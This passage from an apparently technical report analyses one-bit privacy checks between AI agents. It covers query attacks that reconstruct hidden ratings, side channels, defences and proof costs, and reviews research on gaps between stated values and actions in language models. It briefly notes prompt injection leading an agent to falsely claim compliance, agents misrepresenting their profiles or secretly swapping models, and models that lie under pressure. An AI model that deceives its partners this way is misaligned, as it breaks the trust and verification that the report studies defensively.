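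Answers about different purposes also add up, and together they can reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone. The routine repair contract required 2*p* − 4*s* > 0, where *p* is the privacy rating and *s* the speed rating. Of the 256 possible pairs of ratings, 64 pass, so a pass reveals 2 bits. It also shows that the speed rating is at most 7, since privacy can't go above 15. The emergency contract required *p* − 4*s* < 0, which 216 pairs pass, so a pass on that alone reveals 0.25 bits. But only 25 pairs pass both, so for a hospital that already knows about the first pass, the second reveals 1.36 bits.

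Two-sided checks are open to the same kind of search. The supplier's honest 13 passes, so it knows that the hospital's rating is between 11 and 15. If it runs the check again with a false 11 and fails, the rating must be 14 or 15. If a false 12 then passes, the rating is 14. When a check compares ten pairs of ratings and passes only if every pair is within 2, a supplier that has passed once can vary one rating at a time. Each rating takes at most three more checks, so 30 more checks are enough to reveal all ten of the hospital's ratings.

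Biometrics researchers have carried out a larger version of this attack. A face-recognition system stores a *template*, a list of numbers that describes a person's face, and accepts a new photo if its numbers are close enough. Newer systems make the comparison under encryption and return only accept or reject. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, reconstructed templates of 512 numbers from those answers alone. Their attacker can submit any list of numbers and proceeds as follows:

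1. It submits other people's faces until one passes by accident. If the system wrongly accepts 1 face in 1,000, this takes about 1,000 attempts.
2. It moves away from the passing point in a random direction until it is sure to fail, then halves the gap between pass and fail 20 times. This gives a point almost exactly on the boundary.
3. It repeats the second step until it has 513 boundary points. They are all the same distance from the hidden template, so a set of linear equations gives the template's position.

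That comes to about 1,000 + 20 × 513 = 11,260 attempts. Across the settings the researchers tried, between 97.6% and 100% of reconstructions had an error below 1% of the system's threshold. When they added a model of what human faces look like, about 2,000 attempts were enough. The attack doesn't require breaking the encryption, so it would work equally well against a garbled circuit. But it needs a template that stays the same and a system that allows thousands of attempts.

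An attacker probably has a shortcut for values like the one the face model provides for faces. If agents built on the same language model tend to have similar profiles, the attacker can start from a typical profile and search only for the differences.

For lists of yes-or-no items, such as refusals, *Analysis of Biometric Authentication Protocols in the Blackbox Model* (2011) describes a simpler method called the center search attack. Suppose a check passes if two lists of 30 refusals differ in at most 5 places. The attacker starts from a list that passes and flips entries one after another until the check fails, which puts the list just over the limit. It then flips each entry of that list on its own, and if the check passes, that entry was wrong. The search takes at most 2 × 5 + 30 = 40 checks.

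More informative answers make the attacker's job easier. According to *Exploit the Leak* (2023), if a system also reveals which entries don't match, the number of attempts needed depends on how many values an entry can take and no longer on the length of the list. If it also reveals the size of each mismatch, the attacker needs only a small, fixed number of attempts. Counts are risky too. *AnonPSI* (2023) describes an attacker who joins several private set intersections that report how many items match, and keeps dividing its list until a group has no matches or only matches. A well-meant error message such as "failed on privacy" or "four of six refusals matched" would undo much of the benefit of a one-bit check.

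### Preferences exposed by correct matchings

*Privacy Attacks on Stable Marriage* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Figiel and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence about preferences, as opposed to faces. The stable marriage problem is to pair up two groups, such as medical graduates and clinics, so that no graduate and clinic would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. Everyone submits a ranked list. In the main version of the study, a trusted server computes the matching and reveals only that. All the clinics are dishonest and share everything they learn, and the matching is repeated many times while the graduates' lists stay the same.

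To find a graduate's first choice, every clinic ranks that graduate first. Any stable matching then pairs the graduate with their favourite clinic, because otherwise the two would prefer each other to their assigned partners. With *n* graduates, *n* rounds reveal every first choice, whichever algorithm the server uses. To find the next choice, the clinics already known to be the graduate's favourites rank the graduate last, and all the others rank the graduate first. If the server uses the standard Gale–Shapley algorithm with the clinics making the offers, this reveals every full list within *n*² rounds, or 10,000 for 100 graduates.

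The graduates are better protected if they make the offers, as they do in the US matching programme. If all their first choices are different, the clinics can't learn anything beyond those choices. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tested this harder case on 1,006 artificial instances with 100 agents on each side. In at least half of the instances, the attack recovered at least the top quarter of the list for half of the honest agents. They also tested the attack on eight years of data from a university where 31 to 51 students a year ranked their five favourite projects. It recovered all the top-five choices in three years and missed between one and four choices in another three. They had to fill in the rest of each student's list at random and add copies of students to even out the two sides, though they report that other ways of evening them out made little difference.

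A one-bit check should leak more slowly than this. Each yes or no reveals at most one bit, while learning which of 100 clinics a graduate was matched with can reveal up to 6.6, and a real agent's partners are unlikely to all be colluding. But the leak came entirely from correct outputs, so replacing the server with a perfect cryptographic protocol wouldn't have stopped it.

The study also has a version without a server, in which the graduates send their offers directly to the clinics. Clinics that reject every offer learn the graduates' complete lists in a single run, because each graduate works down their list in order. An agent that answered each failed check with its next-best terms would expose its priorities in the same way.

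### Traces around the answer

Running a check also reveals information that the mathematics doesn't protect. Gopalakrishna's system hides the size of a client's order, but the gateway and anyone watching the network can see which condition an agent tested, who asked, how often and when. He notes that a burst of checks against a trading limit reveals trading activity. Similarly, a competitor that saw a hospital test five suppliers on patient privacy in one week could guess that a contract was coming up. Gopalakrishna suggests padding (adding dummy traffic) and batching (sending many checks together), but didn't test either. Dummy checks take computing time, and batching makes the agents wait.

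Encrypting the answer may not hide it from outsiders. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026), which describes an earlier version of the face-recognition attack, points out that an attacker can learn the result by watching whether the system lets someone in. Similarly, if the hospital and the supplier announce a contract soon after a check, everyone can infer that it passed.

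The time a check takes can also reveal information. Suppose the supplier's software compares two lists of refusals and stops at the first mismatch. A quick no means the mismatch was near the top of the list. Attackers can measure such differences remotely. *Certified Side Channels* (2019) reports an attack over a network on a server that signs timestamps. The server's signing time was correlated with the length of the secret random number used for each signature. By collecting signatures made with unusually short numbers, an attacker could gather enough partial information to work out the signing key. The standard remedy is to make the software always take the same time, which makes every check as slow as the slowest one.

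If the agents are language models, they may also say more than yes or no, such as "Yes, comfortably", which reveals more than "yes". *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) proves that agents can convey the same information about a task and still leak different amounts about the rest of their private state. A fixed format, in which the task information completely determines the message, is one way to limit the leak to what the task requires. Ordinary software should therefore send the answer, with nothing added by the language model.

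Finally, a reused commitment can reveal that different checks involve the same agent. In the small example with remainders modulo 47, the supplier sealed its 13 as 18. If it sends 18 to two hospitals under different names, the hospitals can tell that they are dealing with the same supplier and combine their answers. Repeats are easy to find even in very large collections. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, collected the public encryption keys of billions of WhatsApp accounts and found some keys that recurred hundreds of times across different accounts. Those repeats probably came from faulty software or fraud, but reused commitments would be just as easy to spot.

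### Limits, fixed questions and fresh commitments

The most direct defence is to limit the number of checks. The same WhatsApp study shows what can happen without an effective limit. The service lets an app check whether a phone number has an account, and returns true or false. Gegenhuber and colleagues sent about 7,000 numbers a second from one university server and confirmed 3.5 billion accounts. They didn't try to disguise this, and WhatsApp didn't stop them. The company has since fixed the problem, and the researchers confirmed the fix.

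The limit on checks must be far stricter for values than for faces. A cap of 100 attempts would make the attack on 512-number templates hopeless, but four checks can expose a rating from 0 to 15. A separate cap for each partner doesn't help when partners share their answers. The supplier's agent takes part in every check, so it can keep a total across all partners and stop after, say, two different questions about the same rating. But a competitor could then use up the allowance with pointless checks and leave the supplier unable to answer a real customer. Rahimi and colleagues also suggest detecting sequences of queries that search for the boundary. Thresholds of 8, 12, 14 and 13 would be easy to spot if one hospital sent them all, but much harder if they were spread across four hospitals.

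Fixed public requirements avoid most of this. If every hospital uses "at least 12", the supplier reveals no more by answering a thousand of them than by answering one. With three standard levels, at 4, 8 and 12, all the answers together would show only which group of four ratings the supplier's rating falls in, which is 2 bits if the ratings are equally likely. However, a standard level is easier to game and might not quite suit a particular hospital's purpose.

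Fixing the wording isn't enough for two-sided checks, because an agent can enter a different rating each time. Reusing commitments made in advance would prevent this but also make the agents easy to link.

The supplier can avoid the link by sealing the same rating again with new randomness. In the small example, the commitment to a rating of 13 is 18 when *t* is 5 and 7 when *t* is 6. Any number of fresh Pedersen commitments reveal nothing about the rating. However, nothing then stops the supplier from sealing a 13 for one hospital and a 9 for another.

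An OR proof can avoid this problem. Suppose 100 suppliers each register one commitment in public. A supplier can then make a fresh commitment and prove that it holds the same rating as one of the registered commitments, without showing which one. It can only do this for its own entry, since it doesn't know how to open the others. The simple OR proofs described earlier grow with the length of the register. This method is only worthwhile if the supplier deals with hospitals under different names or wants to hide from outsiders, because a hospital about to sign a contract already knows who its supplier is.

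### Answers that are sometimes wrong

The agents can also add random errors to the answer. In *randomised response*, the check gives the true answer with probability 75% and the opposite answer otherwise. A supplier that meets the requirement gets a yes 75% of the time, and one that doesn't gets a yes 25% of the time, so either answer is at most three times as likely for one rating as for another. *Differential privacy*, the general theory of such guarantees, measures them with a parameter ε, where *e*^ε is the largest ratio allowed. Here ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. A smaller ε means better privacy.

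The agents have to add the errors in a joint computation, because a supplier adding them alone would always choose a yes, and it can't give a zero-knowledge proof of a false statement. In a garbled circuit, each agent could enter two random bits. The circuit would reverse the answer if the agents' first bits differ and their second bits also differ. This happens a quarter of the time, and neither agent can influence it as long as its bits can't depend on the other's.

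If the requirement is "at least 12" and all ratings are equally likely, the noisy answer reveals 0.14 bits on average, compared with 0.81 for an exact one. But the noisy answer is wrong a quarter of the time. Among 16 suppliers, one with each rating, four qualify, and an average of three of those get a yes. An average of three of the 12 that don't qualify also get one. A supplier with a yes is therefore only 50% likely to meet the requirement.

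The protection wears off if the hospital can repeat the question and each answer has a new random error. It can take the majority of the answers, and the errors increasingly cancel out:

| Number of answers | Total ε | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 25% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 10.4% |
| 11 | 12.1 | 3.4% |
| 21 | 23.1 | 0.6% |

The supplier can prevent this by keeping the first noisy answer and giving it again whenever the same question comes up. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) found a similar effect in a different setting, where firms disguise their prices and costs before putting them into a prompt for a language model. The study had 60 firms ask 16 questions each, all of which included the same product's price and cost. When every question used a new random disguise, an attacker recovered more of the true numbers as the questions accumulated. When one disguise served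 for the whole sequence, recovery stayed close to its level after a single question. (Fresh Pedersen commitments are different, because they leave an attacker nothing to average.)

If the answer is stored, a quarter of qualifying suppliers would fail every time, with no way to correct the result. A hospital can also get around the stored answer by asking about "at least 11" and "at least 13", because the two answers have separate random errors but give nearly the same information about the rating.

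Ah-Fat and Huth take a different approach to noise, arguing that differential privacy doesn't model what an attacker already believes and that its concern with repeated queries is unrealistic for uses such as auctions. Their method treats each computation as a single event and searches for the random distortion that best hides the inputs within a given limit on accuracy. The result depends on estimating the attacker's beliefs correctly. They also accept that some uses, such as voting, could hardly tolerate any distortion. Deciding who may handle patient records seems to be another such use, but a hospital could use noisy answers to narrow a long list of suppliers and run the exact check only on the finalists.

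## Measured costs and attack tests of working systems

Nobody appears to have timed a one-bit check on agents' values. The closest available figures come from systems that prove an order is within a limit or a driver is old enough. Checking a stated rating against a threshold uses the same arithmetic as the order limit, on much smaller numbers, so those timings should carry over fairly well. The evidence is less direct for two-sided checks and for conditions that need judgement.

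### The Zero-Knowledge Proof Gateway

Gopalakrishna designed his gateway mainly for agents in different departments of one company. A prover program runs next to the private data. The gateway issues a nonce for each request, looks up the signed condition in the registry and verifies the proof. It then adds the result to an audit log, where each entry includes a hash of the previous one so that nobody can change an old entry undetected.

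Language models decide when to ask for a proof, but they don't make or check it. An attacker who hides instructions in a document can trick an agent into claiming that an order complies, but the agent still can't produce a valid proof.

In the order-limit case, the trading agent sends the proof, the details of the request and a commitment to the $7.35 million. The risk agent gets back "ALLOW" and a reference to the log entry. Existing agent protocols had no place for a proof, so Gopalakrishna defined an attachment for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and for Agent2Agent, which carries messages between agents.

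He timed two versions of the prover. One uses an existing library for Bulletproofs, the compact range proofs. The other, which he intends for teaching and auditing, is about 300 lines of Python and proves each binary digit separately, as in the supplier's proof earlier.

| Version | Size of number | Proof size | Time to make | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 8 bits | 480 bytes | 1.9 ms | 0.42 ms |
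| Bulletproofs | 32 bits | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Bulletproofs | 64 bits | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Digit by digit | 8 bits | 7.1 KB | 191 ms | 194 ms |
| Digit by digit | 32 bits | 28.3 KB | 749 ms | 766 ms |

The 32-bit Bulletproofs row is the paper's main result, but its figures are somewhat low for checking an order, because the row covers one range and an order needs two. A single proof can cover both, and two 32-bit ranges have as many digits as one 64-bit range. The combined proof should therefore be 672 bytes and take about 12 ms to make and 2 ms to check.

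Proofs about ratings take less time because they need fewer binary digits. Proving "at least 12" on a scale from 0 to 15 takes only two. The Python version's times grow in proportion to the number of digits, so even that version should take about 50 ms to make such a proof and another 50 ms to check it.

Combining proofs saves space and checking time when a requirement has many thresholds. A single proof for sixteen 64-bit ranges takes 928 bytes, compared with 10,752 bytes for separate proofs, and checking it takes 13.7 ms instead of 28.5 ms. Making the combined proof takes 173 ms, hardly less than making sixteen separate ones. Sixteen 8-bit ratings have an eighth as many bits, so making their combined proof should take just over 20 ms.

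All these timings are medians from one run on one virtual processor. They come from a single-author preprint by Gopalakrishna, who calls them feasibility evidence. They agree with published measurements of Bulletproofs, and anyone can rerun the code, so they are unlikely to be far off. But they exclude network delays, and agents in distant data centres could spend longer waiting for messages than for proofs. They also cover only proofs that a value lies within a range. Checking a list of refusals would need set membership and AND/OR conditions, which Gopalakrishna leaves for later benchmarks.

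### Attacks on the gateway

Gopalakrishna ran eleven adversarial experiments, and the system behaved as he intended in all of them. They include the replayed proofs and the 2,000 forgery attempts described earlier. In others, he flipped one bit of a valid proof, swapped two of the digit commitments, and tried to register a condition without the governance team's signature. The system rejected all of these. When he edited an old log entry, the change was detectable because it broke the chain of hashes.

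He then sent five orders over a live MCP connection. One was compliant, one had no proof, one had a damaged proof, one reused a valid proof from a different order, and one was over the limit. Only the compliant order went through. He also ran the system on a cluster of connected servers and tested the network rules that isolate the prover. Connections to the prover failed with the rules on and succeeded with them off.

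These tests would apply almost unchanged to ratings, since the gateway handles money and ratings the same way. However, the same person designed the system and the attacks, so the tests cover only the mistakes he thought of. The tests also assume that the committed number is genuine, which is the hardest assumption to justify when testing agents' values.

### Signed profiles and replayed outputs

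An auditor's signature would make it harder for the supplier to invent its ratings, but the supplier would then have to prove that the auditor signed its profile without showing the profile. Kaviani and Setty's *Vega* measures a very similar proof for digital driving licences, which shows that the holder is over a certain age without revealing the birth date or anything else on the licence. This takes much more computation than comparing two numbers, because the proof also has to cover hashing the licence and checking the issuer's signature.

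For a 1,920-byte licence, Vega takes 92 ms to make a proof and 23 ms to check it on a machine with 16 virtual processors. On a single thread, making the proof takes 237 ms and checking it takes 57 ms. The proof is 108 kB. Each licence also needs one-time preparation, which takes 65 ms on all 16 processors and 390 ms on one thread.

A rival system called Crescent makes much smaller proofs of 16 kB but, unlike Vega, needs a *trusted setup*. Several parties jointly generate secret random numbers, and everyone else has to trust that at least one of them was honest. Each new kind of condition requires repeating the setup, which would be a serious drawback for checking values, since each purpose can bring a new requirement.

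Kaviani and Setty say their methods work for any signed document with a fixed format, which could include a value profile. The proof also contains a fresh signature from a key stored in the holder's device, so a thief who copies the licence can't use the copy. The experiments used a simulated device.

The hospital may care more about which model the supplier's agent runs than about what the agent states. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes that a verifier rerun the declared model on recorded inputs and compare the outputs. In the more private version, a zero-knowledge proof shows only that the match is above a threshold. That version takes 13.8 ms to verify, compared with 0.097 ms for a version with ordinary signatures and hashes. Rerunning the model takes extra time. The threshold has to allow for random variation, because a language model can give different outputs for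 the same input. In tests of nine models from seven providers, this variation differed by a factor of 5.8.

Zhou also gives a formula for how much a series of successful replays proves. Suppose an agent secretly uses a different model in a fraction ε of its interactions, and every such replay exposes it. It passes *n* random replays with probability (1 − ε)^*n*. If the hospital accepts a risk α of being fooled, it can conclude that

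ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*).

With 100 successful replays and a 5% risk, ε is at most about 3%. Replays test conduct more directly than any proof about a stated rating, but they only show which model produced the outputs, so a supplier would pass every replay even if its declared model were careless with patient records.

Another part of Zhou's design is closer to a hidden value profile. An agent can prove that the list of tools in its signed certificate meets a condition without showing the other entries, which competitors might find useful. A signed list of refusals could work the same way.

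Two other agent systems add little evidence on how much time and computation a values check would take. Before Gopalakrishna built his system, *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) proposed proofs that an agent's private data complies with a policy, but its proof times were drawn from a probability distribution in a simulation that never ran the cryptography. NiyamAI, by Katkar and colleagues, lets an agent use a tool only after a proof that a separate judge model ran correctly. A values check would need to hide the data being judged, but according to Gopalakrishna, NiyamAI hides the judge's weights (the numbers that make up the model) instead.

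### Prime Match: two-sided matching at a bank

The best evidence on two-sided checks in everyday use comes from finance. Investment funds that want to trade a large block of shares prefer to find a partner privately, because the price may move against them if other traders find out. J.P. Morgan helped by sending clients a list of shares it wanted to trade, but the list revealed some of what other clients had been trading. In *Prime Match*, Polychroniadou, Asharov and colleagues (2023) describe a private replacement that had been in production since September 2021. They believe it was the first system of its kind to run live in traditional finance.

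Each client enters how many shares of each company it wants to buy or sell, with 0 for no interest. If one client wants to buy 100 shares and another wants to sell 200, the system reports a match of 100.

Prime Match finds the smaller of two numbers with a comparison that would also work for ratings. For example, 13 and 14 are 1101 and 1110 in binary. At each digit, from left to right, the method starts with 1, adds the first number's digit, subtracts the second's, and adds a running total. The total stays at 0 until the digits differ, and is then too far from 0 for any later result to be 0. The results are 1, 1, 0 and −14, followed by the final total, 16. A 0 anywhere in this list means that the first number is at most the second.

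These steps involve only addition, subtraction and multiplication by known constants, so the clients can carry them out on hidden digits:

1. Each client splits every digit into two random-looking parts that add up to it, and gives one part to the other client.
2. Both clients do the calculation on the parts they hold. They multiply the results by random numbers they have agreed on, and shuffle them in an agreed order.
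3. The bank adds the two clients' results together. It can see whether the list contains a 0, but not where the 0 was or what the other numbers were.

The full protocol adds commitments and zero-knowledge proofs so that a client can't cheat. Checking whether two agents' ratings differ by at most 2 would take two such comparisons. The helper in the bank's position would see the result of each, so if they differed by more than 2, it would know which agent's rating was higher.

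The test version processed about ten companies' shares per second on ordinary computers. In production, matching two clients against the bank's own list took 24 seconds for 100 companies and nearly 22 minutes for 5,000. This is fast enough for the bank, which starts a round of matching every half hour. Before approving the system, the bank showed a prototype to almost 20 hedge funds over six months. The funds didn't want to install software or communicate with one another, so their part runs in a web browser and all messages go through the bank.

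Clients can't cheat in this arrangement, but they must place some trust in the bank, which could impersonate one client to another. Polychroniadou and colleagues argue that regulation and reputation will keep the bank honest. Two agents acting for strangers might have no such intermediary, and would then need a way to confirm each other's identity directly.

A match reveals more than one bit. The client that offered 200 shares and sold 100 learns that the buyer wanted exactly 100, while the buyer learns only that the seller offered at least 100. If there is no match, neither learns how many shares the other entered, or whether the other was interested in that company at all. The bank carries out every match immediately, so a client that enters a false order to probe the market has to trade if the order matches. In a compatibility check, a supplier that enters false ratings to probe a hospital's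 values loses nothing, unless a yes commits both sides to the contract.

The paper also shows why holding agents to earlier commitments in a two-sided check takes so much data. A garbled circuit that compares two small ratings has a few dozen gates, or a kilobyte or two of data. Checking one commitment made with SHA-256, a standard hash function, adds about 22,000 AND gates, or roughly 700 KB. Prime Match needs only about 25 KB per company because its arithmetic works directly on commitments like Pedersen's.

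### Proving what a language model computed

If the check uses a language model to judge whether the supplier "handles patient records responsibly", the supplier has to prove that running the agreed model on its hidden profile produced a yes. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. Gopalakrishna cites that figure as a reason to leave such proofs out of his gateway, but newer systems are much faster.

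*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves runs of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, on a single graphics processor. Proving a run of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6 cents. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, but proving a run still takes at least 41 times as long as running the model. The proof is about 141 MB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

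The model in the proof also differs slightly from the original. Rounding in ordinary model arithmetic varies with the software and hardware, so Solberg used exact whole-number arithmetic instead. In a test on Wikipedia text, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Two agents that used the whole-number version as their judge would therefore sometimes get a different verdict from the original's.

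Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, which is the bigger problem for a value check. They reveal some intermediate numbers from the model's calculation, which could expose parts of the profile. Solberg recommends the system for open models and for verifiers such as auditors.

He also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system whose zero-knowledge proofs are about 19 MB each. It has proved runs of a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 16 billion parameters for each token. By default, a proof covers one output token, which is enough for a judge that answers yes or no. On one graphics processor, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second when it proves 24 texts of 1,024 tokens together. That averages 9 seconds per text, but the whole batch takes nearly four minutes, and a single agent might have to wait for all of it. Solberg says the proofs hide the model's weights, but a value check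 needs to hide the text the model reads.

FlashProve's secrecy guarantee also limits how many batches it can prove. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, removes that limit by using fresh randomness in each proof to hide everything that depends on the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer. It takes about 6.3 seconds to prove one part of a layer, but its total time is only projected, even for a model as small as GPT-2.

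### What fits within an agent's response time

Gopalakrishna allows 10 to 50 ms for a check inside an agent's tool call, and 100 ms to 1 second when one agent hands a task to another. The measurements suggest the following times for values, before network delays:

| Requirement | Nearest measurement | Time to make and check | Fits within |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | Gopalakrishna, 8-bit ranges | 2 to 4 ms | A tool call |
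| Sixteen thresholds | Gopalakrishna, scaled to 8 bits | About 25 ms | A tool call |
| Threshold on a signed profile | Kaviani and Setty | 115 to 294 ms | A handover |
| Comparison of two hidden ratings | Polychroniadou and colleagues | About 100 ms each, in bulk | A handover, if there are few |
| Judgement by a language model | Solberg | Nearly 2 minutes | Neither |

If each of ten ratings must be within 2 points of the other agent's, the check needs 20 comparisons, which would take about 2 seconds at Prime Match's speed. It would probably be faster in practice because ratings have fewer digits than share orders.

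These limits matter most for checks that agents repeat all day, such as one before every file transfer. A hospital that checks a supplier once before signing a contract could wait two minutes. For judgement-based requirements, secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle than speed. An enclave would overcome both if the agents trust the hardware.

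## Whether stated values match what an agent does

Suppose the supplier's agent flawlessly proves that its committed privacy rating is at least 12. The hospital wants to know how the agent will treat patient records, and no proof about the rating can establish that. Gopalakrishna has the same problem with order amounts and considers it a tighter limit on systems like his than the resources needed to make proofs.

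A valid proof could mislead the hospital in several ways:

- The profile may be false. The supplier knows that its agent cares little about privacy and writes 13 to win the contract.
- The profile may be sincere but wrong. The agent gives 13 as its honest answer, and its conduct doesn't match.
- The profile may be out of date. The 13 was accurate until the supplier switched to a cheaper model or rewrote the agent's instructions.

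Contracts and penalties can discourage lying, but they do little about sincere mistakes. Most of the relevant experiments study these mistakes by asking language models what they value and then seeing what they choose.

### Stated values and choices

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compares the values that language models state with the actions they choose. It covers 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as work or health. For each value in each setting, a model rated how much it agreed with the value and, in a separate task, chose between two described actions, one consistent with the value and one against it. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, disagreed with "social power" in the setting of health in Nigeria but chose the action consistent with it.

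The rating and the choice conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. The models agreed with most values most of the time, so many of the matches could be due to chance. Shen and colleagues also report an F1 score, which measures how closely the values a model rejects in one task match those it rejects in the other. Random answers would score about 0.3, and the seven models scored between 0.18 and 0.56.

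For the hospital, some mismatches are worse than others:

| Model | Endorsed the value, chose against it | Rejected the value, chose for it | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |

An agent that endorses privacy but acts against it would pass a check based only on stated values. GPT-3.5-turbo had the worst overall score but almost never endorsed a value and then acted against it, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 25 times as often. However, the "actions" were only choices among sentences written by a language model.

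*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 3,000 dilemmas, each a choice between two actions supported by different values. In one, an AI system discovers that another is overstating how well an experimental drug works, but terminally ill children will die without the drug. The researchers ranked 16 values for each model by counting which values its choices favored. They also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which value mattered more in every possible pair.

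The correlation between how the models said they ranked 16 values and the ranking revealed by their choices was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. With only 16 values, correlations this small are compatible with no relationship. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but first when they had to choose. A hospital that required agents to state a high priority for privacy would therefore have rejected both models.

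The choices were also more consistent than the statements. On a measure where 1 is perfect consistency, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.76 for its choices across five kinds of setting and 0.55 for its answers across five wordings of the question. However, in the choices of ten models, privacy ranked on average about six places higher when an action affected people than when it affected other AI systems. A good rating for patient privacy may therefore be weak evidence of how the supplier's agent would treat the hospital agent's secrets.

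Part of the gap comes from how researchers ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, repeated the comparison with 24 models and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their values. Excluding those answers left only firm preferences and raised the correlation between stated and revealed rankings from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. A profile format that lets an agent leave entries blank should therefore be more accurate, but it would also contain less information. Every model was neutral on at least 48% of the questions about values, and a threshold can't test a blank entry. When the models could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them because they rarely took a side.

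An obvious fix is to put the profile in the agent's instructions. Mahajan and colleagues tried this with each model's own stated ranking. It helped a few small models but made many others worse, including all the Claude models. They point to earlier work in which similar instructions helped much more with three values than with six, so a short profile with only the entries relevant to a given purpose might work better.

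Both people and AI models show a gap between their stated values and what they do. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people in the United States a standard values questionnaire, then had them choose actions in situations taken from Reddit posts. The correlation between questionnaire answers and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. The models made almost the same choices as one another, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between any two, while the people differed widely.

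If suppliers' agents were that similar, a check that passed one and failed another would mostly reflect differences in how they describe themselves. But the similarity may be limited to everyday advice. In Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas, the leading models all ranked privacy first or second, but two ranked care for others in the top three and two others ranked it tenth or eleventh.

Having the agent think before it acts doesn't reliably help either. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which of ten values they would encourage in response to a request for advice. The models then wrote the advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning. In three of the four models, the advice matched the stated values less well after reasoning. GPT-4o's match score fell from 0.45 to 0.42, where chance would give about 0.30. It worked better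 to have a separate group of agents compare the finished reply with the target values and rewrite it. A supplier could filter its agent's messages this way, but the hospital would need assurance that the filter was running.

### Whether a model can describe itself

A sincere profile is only useful if the agent knows how it behaves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine evaluations of behaviours such as lying under pressure and giving in when a user pushes back. They measured how often each model showed a behaviour in different situations, then asked the model to predict those rates. The table shows how well various predictions matched the measured behaviour, averaged over models and evaluations.

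| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, knowing only the kind of situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model describes itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model describes AI agents in general after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

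When a model describes itself, it seems to rely on a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Models' estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower when they were asked about themselves than when they were asked the same question about AI agents in general. Of the models tested, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no better than the smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies.

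A hospital could therefore usually predict the supplier's agent's misbehaviour better from other models' records than by asking the agent. Other models' records are less useful where agents differ most from one another. Two of the evaluations test whether an agent follows company policy while using tools, which is fairly close to what the hospital cares about. In these, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.01 and 0.08. Other models' behaviour correlated at −0.09 in the first and 0.38 in the second, so it was a better predictor only in the second.

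Models know a little more about their working habits, such as when they ask the user a question. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) asked 14 models about 23 habits. The models identified their own most common behaviour 51% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The paper also profiled the behaviour of 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. When a model's profile from a random tenth of the tasks was compared with every model's profile from the remaining tasks, the closest match was the same model 80% of the time. Habits aren't values, but this suggests that a profile based on observed behaviour can carry over to new tasks.

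### Agents at work

Many of these experiments have a model pick an answer or write advice. The supplier's agent also has tools and standing instructions, and it deals with a partner that has its own interests. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and found very different values in the two formats. It also points out that the software around a model affects how the agent behaves. An accurate profile of the supplier's model might therefore not apply to the supplier's agent.

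*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the setting closest to two agents striking a deal. It estimates a model's preferences from separate questions and uses them to predict what the model does in the last round of economic games, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with, which is one of the first things a negotiating partner would want to know.

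*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Their choices were consistent enough that rankings fitted to them predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays and other texts for a competition. The prompt promised that if the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome near either the top or the bottom of the model's own ranking. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the text written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8%.

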